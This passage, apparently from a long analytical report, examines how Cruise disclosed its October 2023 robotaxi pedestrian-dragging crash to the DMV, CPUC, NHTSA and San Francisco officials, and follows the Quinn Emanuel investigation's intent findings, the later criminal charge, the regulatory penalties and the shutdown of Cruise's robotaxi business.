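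The DMV's later remarks give some indication of whether it had seen the Full Video. When Cruise showed it a different recording on 13 October, an official objected, "this is not the video we saw, where is the 9 camera view?" The Full Video has nine views, so the official had probably seen at least part of it, although the 14-second recording also seems to have combined several cameras. However, in *Declaration of Ashlyn Kong in Support of Order to Show Cause*, Kong (2023), the CPUC's lead analyst on automated vehicles, swore that DMV staff said on 11 October that they wanted a longer video than Cruise had shared. This is limited evidence that the DMV had not seen the Full Video, because it had by then requested footage that would be longer than the Full Video too, starting a minute before the impact and continuing until police asked for the car to be disabled.

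Quinn Emanuel concluded that Wood probably played the Full Video or tried to, but that connection problems quite likely kept the DMV from seeing the dragging. This conclusion fits most of the evidence. The meeting notes mention no interruptions, but Wood messaged Raman at noon, "sorry for the bandwidth issues". Several Cruise employees insisted that the video played to the end at least once, and some recalled officials looking away in shock.

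Wood and Raman also remembered him telling the DMV that the car had gone to a "minimal risk condition". This is not in the notes either. If he did say it, a specialist might have understood that the car had tried to pull over, but would not have learned that a woman was underneath it.

Cruise lost much of the DMV's remaining trust over the next two weeks. On 10 October, the DMV asked for all nine camera views. Cruise debated internally what to send, citing legal concerns, and at a meeting the next day "did not commit to anything", in one employee's words. On 13 October, it presented a nine-minute recording from six cameras, without the low front views that showed the impact and the pullover most clearly. The DMV insisted on the original video, and Cruise uploaded it that day, ten days after the first briefing.

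At a meeting about other matters on 16 October, a DMV official accused Cruise of having "misled" the agency. A Highway Patrol official said the company had an "affirmative duty" to volunteer such facts. During the meeting, two Cruise employees assured each other by message that the DMV had seen the full video and "did not notice". That evening, a Highway Patrol official told Raman that his side felt "punked". She told colleagues that regulators "rely on us a lot more than we anticipate", but believed she had repaired the relationship.

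Eight days later, the DMV suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits, issuing a separate order for each. Both orders cited the car's behavior after the collision and Cruise's failure on 3 October to disclose the pullover maneuver. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date for the suspensions.

The California DMV relied on a different rule for each of Cruise's permits. For the testing permit, it used a rule about acts or omissions that create "an unreasonable risk to the public". For the deployment permit, which the car was using, it used a rule against companies that have "misrepresented any information related to safety". The Quinn Emanuel report quotes only the order for the testing permit, so its readers do not see that the DMV treated Cruise's silence as misrepresentation under the deployment permit.

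The DMV wrote that it had learned of the second movement from another government agency. Bloomberg News identified that agency as NHTSA, which had received the Full Video on the first afternoon.

### The city officials who saw the car move

The day's last briefing, for San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials, went very differently. Estrada had little trust in the transport agency and considered its representative "only capable of looking for fault on us". Senior staff feared that the agency would leak the video. Others argued for showing the Full Video, though they had not yet watched it. The team did not meet to prepare, and its agenda did not mention the dragging.

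This time the video played properly. A fire official asked whether the car had stopped and then moved again, and Wood replayed the recording up to six times. Another asked whether the video really showed the car driving on with the woman beneath it. Cruise's staff confirmed that it did, and Wood explained that the car had been trying to pull over.

Two of the four Cruise employees present were watching the Full Video for the first time. One called the renewed movement a "jolt of lightning". The other said it "jumped out" but did not notice the dragging itself. No colleague from the earlier briefings had warned them.

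Their reactions make it harder to believe that a roomful of DMV officials saw the same footage clearly twice and missed the movement. They also show that Cruise's method could work, but only if the connection was good and an official asked the right question.

The Mayor's transportation adviser had watched the Full Video that morning over a faulty connection. According to Raman, the adviser noticed the car move again but did not ask about the dragging. Raman said she also noticed the movement for the first time during that viewing. Wood knew what the movement meant but did not mention it.

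### The CPUC and the 15-day delay

The CPUC received no video on 3 October. Jose Alvarado, a government affairs manager at Cruise, phoned Kong at about 12:30 p.m. and followed talking points that left out the pullover and the dragging. Alvarado told Quinn Emanuel that he had offered to play the Full Video, warning that it was hard to watch, and that Kong had declined. Kong swore that Alvarado made no such offer.

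Quinn Emanuel found that internal messages from before the dispute gave some support to Alvarado's claim that he offered to show the CPUC the video. Raman wrote on 10 October that Cruise had made the offer, and Alvarado repeated this on 24 October. But Raman was not reported to be on the call, and by 24 October she had to ask Alvarado whether Cruise had shared the video. The messages show that Alvarado did not invent the offer after the CPUC complained, but they are probably not independent evidence that he made it.

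Kong also swore that Alvarado told her the car "immediately stopped and contacted remote assistance". This allegation is more serious than the dispute over the offer, but Quinn Emanuel's account of the call does not address it. If Kong is right, Alvarado gave a regulator the same false impression that Cruise gave reporters that day.

The CPUC asked for information and video on 5 October and gave Cruise two weeks to respond. Kong said she asked at a meeting on 18 October whether there was any other relevant information. Alvarado said a video was on its way but did not mention the dragging. In its written answer the next day, Cruise said the car had tried to reach a minimal risk condition "by pulling out of the lane before coming to its final stop position". The answer did not mention that the woman was underneath the car, although the accompanying Full Video showed it.

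This omission is particularly hard to excuse because the DMV had angrily complained about the same thing on 16 October. Alvarado had spent that evening trying to calm a DMV official, who told him that Cruise had still not gone over the end of the video in detail.

On 1 December, a commissioner and a judge at the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) ordered Cruise to show cause why it should not face sanctions (*Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling Ordering Cruise LLC*, 2023). They alleged that the company had withheld a full account for 15 days. They also noted that omitting essential facts can break the CPUC's rule against misleading it, even if the company did not intend to mislead.

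Their other complaint concerned Cruise's blog post of 24 October, which claimed that the company had "proactively shared information" with the DMV, the CPUC and NHTSA, "including the full video". Cruise had initiated contact with all three agencies, but each had to request the video. *Declaration of Bezawit Dilgassa* (2023), sworn by the CPUC analyst who sent the data request, states that the analyst received no proactive offer of footage.

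### Why showing the video was not enough

Quinn Emanuel called the debate over which video the DMV saw "really beside the point", because Cruise indisputably never told the agency that its car had dragged the woman. The lawyers thought Cruise should have explained the dragging aloud at every briefing on 3 October, even if the video had played perfectly, and that sending a copy later did not remove that duty.

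Quinn Emanuel also rejected the defense that some of the people giving the briefings did not know. It concluded that Cruise's government affairs staff should have called NHTSA and the DMV back after the engineers presented their analysis at midday.

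## The finding on intent, the criticism and the consequences

Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had told its regulators too little, but that "the evidence reviewed to date does not establish" that Cruise's leaders or employees intended to mislead regulators or hide details of the crash from them. This is weaker than a finding that nobody had such an intent, because it would also be true if the evidence were incomplete. The finding does not cover the press. The lawyers said Cruise had let reporters believe something untrue, but did not say whether the company had deceived them deliberately.

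Other passages make a stronger claim. The summary of findings in the report that Cruise filed says the company "had the intent to affirmatively disclose" the dragging at each of its meetings on 3 October, and the closing pages repeat this. A lack of evidence that Cruise intended to deceive is not enough to show that it intended to disclose. Two of the four employees who briefed the city officials did not know about the dragging, so they cannot have intended to disclose it. The evidence supports the narrower claim that Cruise planned to play a video in which the dragging was visible and to answer questions about it.

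### The argument from the Full Video

The firm's case for good faith depends on what Cruise did with the Full Video. On 3 October the company gave it to NHTSA, played it for the city officials and, by Alvarado's account, offered it to the CPUC. The lawyers found it "implausible" that Cruise would give the video to one agency while trying to hide it from another, especially since regulators talk to each other.

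Employees' private messages support the firm's finding on intent better than anything they later told its lawyers. Rubenstein expected NHTSA to ask questions once it had the video, and two employees who exchanged messages on 16 October believed that the DMV had already seen it. When West asked Bleich after the suspension what the DMV's concerns were, Bleich replied that Cruise had shown the full video, but that both sides had focused on whether the car was to blame for the first collision. People who had agreed on a deception would have had little reason to write this way to each other, although by late October they may have expected others to read their messages.

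The argument's weakness is that it assumes Cruise acted with a single intent. The lawyers themselves found that nobody was in charge and that each team prepared for its meetings separately. If so, the decision to upload a video for NHTSA is weak evidence of what anyone wanted the DMV to know. Cruise also uploaded the video after the DMV briefing, in response to a request, and discussed the dragging with the city officials only because they asked about it. Both episodes show that Cruise would not refuse or lie when an official asked directly, but they do not show that it was willing to volunteer the information.

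The likelihood of discovery does not rule out concealment either. Cruise's communications staff kept the dragging from reporters even after an engineer had warned that outsiders could discover it.

### "Lucky they didn't ask"

Most of the evidence on the other side concerns the DMV. An employee who had not attended the 3 October meeting told the lawyers that a colleague who had was relieved, and had reportedly said that the car had moved and "we're kind of lucky they didn't ask". A second interviewee had heard a similar account, with the words "phew, DMV didn't notice" and "we dodged a bullet". In a text message on 17 November, another employee wrote that he had heard a participant call it lucky that the officials "didn't pick up on the dragging". He later told the lawyers that he had not heard the remark directly and could not remember who had passed it on, but that it was "the general consensus"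 about the meeting.

This is all hearsay, but the firm accepted it as some evidence that two senior employees were relieved. It answered that relief does not establish an intent to deceive "in the first instance". That is a fair answer about the meeting, but it does not address the days that followed. Anyone who realized on 3 October that the DMV had missed the dragging could have called the agency, yet Cruise took ten days to send it the video. Such silence can be deliberate even if the original failure was an accident. The lawyers attributed the silence to poor leadership, misjudgment and a lack of coordination, without seriously considering whether some people preferred it.

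After the NHTSA briefing, Cruise's staff edited their talking points and marked the question about the car's movement after the impact "[Not discussed]", so they knew the subject had not come up. But someone trying to hide the dragging would be unlikely to note the omission, and the edit looks more like ordinary record-keeping.

The 12-second clip linked in the DMV agenda is also ambiguous evidence of intent. Raman had asked for it at 1:12 a.m., before she or Estrada knew about the dragging, so the clip cannot originally have been meant to hide it. But by the time the team met to prepare for the DMV, the Full Video had been available for more than four hours, and the agenda did not link to it. Someone may have forgotten to add the link, which is believable in a company this disorganized, but that is a guess because the report does not explain why the agenda linked to the clip instead.

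### An unfinished review

The lawyers interviewed nobody at the agencies, so their account of what officials saw on 3 October comes largely from the people those officials accused of not showing it to them. The firm also failed to get some interviews with Cruise's employees and contractors, but did not consider them essential. That judgement is more convincing on intent than on who knew what on the night of the crash, since the remote operators took no part in the briefings.

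The lawyers were still reading documents when they delivered the report, and they reserved the right to change it. Smith called this caveat "particularly prudent" given Cruise's failure to correct its first statements.

Smith was more troubled by General Motors' position as a joint client. The report quotes Cruise's internal messages at length but includes none from General Motors' internal discussions, and almost nothing about how the two companies dealt with each other. A footnote says that Cruise "largely operates independently of GM", yet pressure from General Motors led Cruise to include the dragging in the 30-Day report. Smith noted that the Quinn Emanuel report neither names nor quotes anyone from General Motors' side of that exchange.

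None of this is evidence that General Motors did anything wrong, and in its one recorded intervention it favored disclosure. But the report does not establish when General Motors learned of the dragging or what it advised before November, so the report does not clear the parent company.

Outsiders are unlikely to be able to fill the gap. Cruise sent the report to its three regulators with a letter that partly waived attorney-client privilege, which keeps communications between lawyers and their clients confidential. The waiver covers the report and the communications of Cruise's in-house lawyers between 2 October and 3 November 2023 about the crash and the company's response to regulators. It excludes privileged communications with General Motors and with outside law firms, including Quinn Emanuel.

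### The reception

News coverage focused on the leadership failures. Axios called the report "scathing", and an Autopian headline described Cruise as "terrified" of the media. Luu read five news stories before he read the report, and concluded that four were probably by writers who had not read it. In his view, the report contains material both better and worse for Cruise than even the most one-sided stories. A short summary can easily distort the finding on intent by turning "does not establish" into an acquittal or leaving it out.

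Smith also worried that people had come to sum up the event as "a driverless car dragged a pedestrian." He thought this was as incomplete as Cruise's own first statement because it left out the human driver who had hit the woman and fled. Cruise's staff had feared this omission on the first night, but by hiding the dragging they made it the part of the story that people remembered.

### The criminal charge

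In November 2024, ten months after the report came out, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California charged Cruise with providing a false record to NHTSA with the intent to "impede, obstruct, or influence" its investigation. Cruise admitted the charge under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors agree to drop a charge if the company meets certain conditions for a set period. Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, run a safety compliance program and report to prosecutors every year for three years.

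The false record appears to be the 1-Day report, which Cruise filed on the afternoon of 3 October. According to the prosecutors' summary of the agreement, that report was "inaccurate and incomplete" because it omitted the dragging. The prosecutors mention the 10-Day report only for failing to correct the first. The charge can apply to a report filed before NHTSA formally opened its investigation on 16 October. Its wording follows section 1519 of Title 18, a federal statute on falsifying records, which also covers records falsified in contemplation of an investigation.

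Cruise admitted intent as a company. Under federal law, a company is generally liable for a crime that an employee commits in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The admission therefore implies that somebody at Cruise had the intent, but does not show who. It was presumably not the paralegal who drafted the 1-Day report, since he apparently did not know about the dragging. The prosecutors named no individual in their announcement, but said that the employees identified as responsible no longer worked at Cruise.

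The prosecutors and Quinn Emanuel agree about what went wrong at the NHTSA briefing but differ over the written report to the agency, which was central to the criminal case. Quinn Emanuel's argument about intent covers the briefings and the video but not the reports to NHTSA. The firm dealt with those separately, as failures of understanding and supervision.

Quinn Emanuel already had the main facts, including what Fenrick and Rubenstein knew when they received the draft report. The prosecutors' announcement adds no new message or witness. However, the prosecutors also interviewed employees and received some privileged documents, so they may have had more evidence than they described.

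The admission is technically consistent with a finding that the evidence "to date" did not establish intent. But it contradicts the broader impression that Cruise was trying all along to tell its regulators everything, because the company has accepted that it was not doing so in at least the 1-Day report.

Cruise sent NHTSA the Full Video 57 minutes before it filed the report, which still favors Quinn Emanuel's reading, because a company trying to hide the dragging from NHTSA would not have done that. Cruise may have left the dragging out of the report as part of its effort to keep it out of the news. NHTSA publishes data from these reports, and Cruise's policy required its communications director to approve them, whereas the video went to the agency through an upload request marked "CBI", the usual abbreviation for confidential business information. This explanation would fit Cruise's conduct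 toward the press better than it fits the charge, but no investigator has reached this conclusion.

Cruise's admission in a settlement is also weaker evidence than a verdict would be. The company had good reason to accept a modest fine and avoid a trial, and no court tested who intended what. Still, a company with experienced lawyers does not lightly admit to a crime that requires intent.

Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution* described the punishment as relatively light and attributed that to Cruise's internal investigation and cooperation. Prosecutors credited the company for publishing the investigation's findings and for its limited waiver of privilege. The Quinn Emanuel report therefore helped Cruise get better terms when it admitted intent, although the report had not found that intent was established.

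### Departures and recommendations

Cruise had replaced most of its leadership before the report appeared. Vogt and his co-founder Dan Kan, the chief product officer, resigned in November 2023. In December the company dismissed nine executives, including the chief operating officer and the chief legal and policy officer, according to Claims Journal's *GM Self-Driving Unit Cruise Admits to Submitting False Report, Will Pay Fine* (2024). Quinn Emanuel counted 11 employees directly or indirectly involved in the briefings who had left by late January. These 11 probably include some of the nine executives.

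In a separate measure announced on 14 December, Cruise laid off 24 percent of its staff. The layoffs followed the suspension and the halt to driverless service and were not a judgment on individuals' conduct, though some of those laid off had worked on the response to the crash.

Quinn Emanuel probably had some influence on the departures, though they were not a reaction to the published report. During its review, the firm had been briefing the boards of Cruise and General Motors and had advised them to evaluate the senior leaders.

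The Quinn Emanuel report's written recommendations were meant for Cruise's remaining managers and their successors. The lawyers wanted a small regulatory team that would draw on several departments and report directly to the chief executive, with board oversight. They proposed holding regular training on what regulators expect, hiring former senior officials, and removing any employee who resisted the change, "no matter how senior". Every crash report would need approval from a regulatory lawyer and either a chief safety officer or a senior engineer, and Cruise would amend its reports promptly as it learned more.

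The rule on approvals concerns the central issue in the later criminal case, but more approvals might not have been enough, because a senior lawyer had already approved the 1-Day report. An engineer who knew how the car had moved would have been a more useful check, provided the engineer felt free to insist that the report describe the movement.

Smith objected to the stated goal of restoring trust because it implies that Cruise had once earned that trust. He thought the company should worry about being trustworthy rather than being trusted.

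### The penalties

Cruise tried to settle with the CPUC first, offering on 5 January 2024 to pay $75,000 and to give the commission more data on collisions and on stops in a minimal risk condition. A week later a judge refused its request for mediation and ordered it to submit the Quinn Emanuel report along with the proposed settlement. The final sum was $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. That is $7,500 for each of the 15 days that the CPUC said Cruise had withheld a full account, up from $5,000 a day in the first offer.

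NHTSA imposed a larger penalty of $1.5 million in a consent order in September 2024. Cruise did not admit in the order that it had broken the rules. The order required the company to report every 90 days on its mileage, software updates, traffic violations and safety measurements, and to meet regularly with NHTSA, with General Motors representatives present. The initial term was two years, and NHTSA could extend it by up to a year.

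According to the consent order, Cruise reviewed its earlier crash reports and found four more that lacked necessary details about the incident and the role of the automated driving system. All four concerned low-speed crashes without severe injuries. This suggests that Cruise's staff habitually wrote narrow reports, which makes the 3 October omission look less like a plan devised for one crash. But a habit of leaving out the car's role is not innocent either, and NHTSA required Cruise to produce a plan to promote "objective reporting of incidents".

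The three official penalties total about $2.1 million. General Motors' settlement with the injured woman was much larger, at least $8 million according to a person who confirmed it to Claims Journal. General Motors' investors are suing in a federal court in Michigan, alleging that the company misrepresented what Cruise's cars could do and how ready they were for commercial service. Law360's *Cruise Says GM Investors Can't Pursue Robotaxi Fraud Suit* reports that Cruise has asked the judge not to let the suit proceed as a class action.

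### The end of the robotaxi business

By the time Cruise settled the criminal case, its cars were driving again in Phoenix and Dallas with human supervisors aboard. That same week, its competitor Waymo opened its service to everyone in Los Angeles. Courthouse News reported that Waymo was providing more than 150,000 rides a week.

Less than a month later, in December 2024, General Motors announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business, and said it would combine Cruise's technical staff with its own engineers working on driver assistance. The crash and its aftermath had contributed to these commercial problems, because Cruise had spent more than a year without a driverless service while Waymo added cities and passengers.

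The deferred prosecution agreement runs for three years, until November 2027. Cruise therefore owes prosecutors annual reports on its robotaxi safety program, even though the robotaxi service no longer exists.
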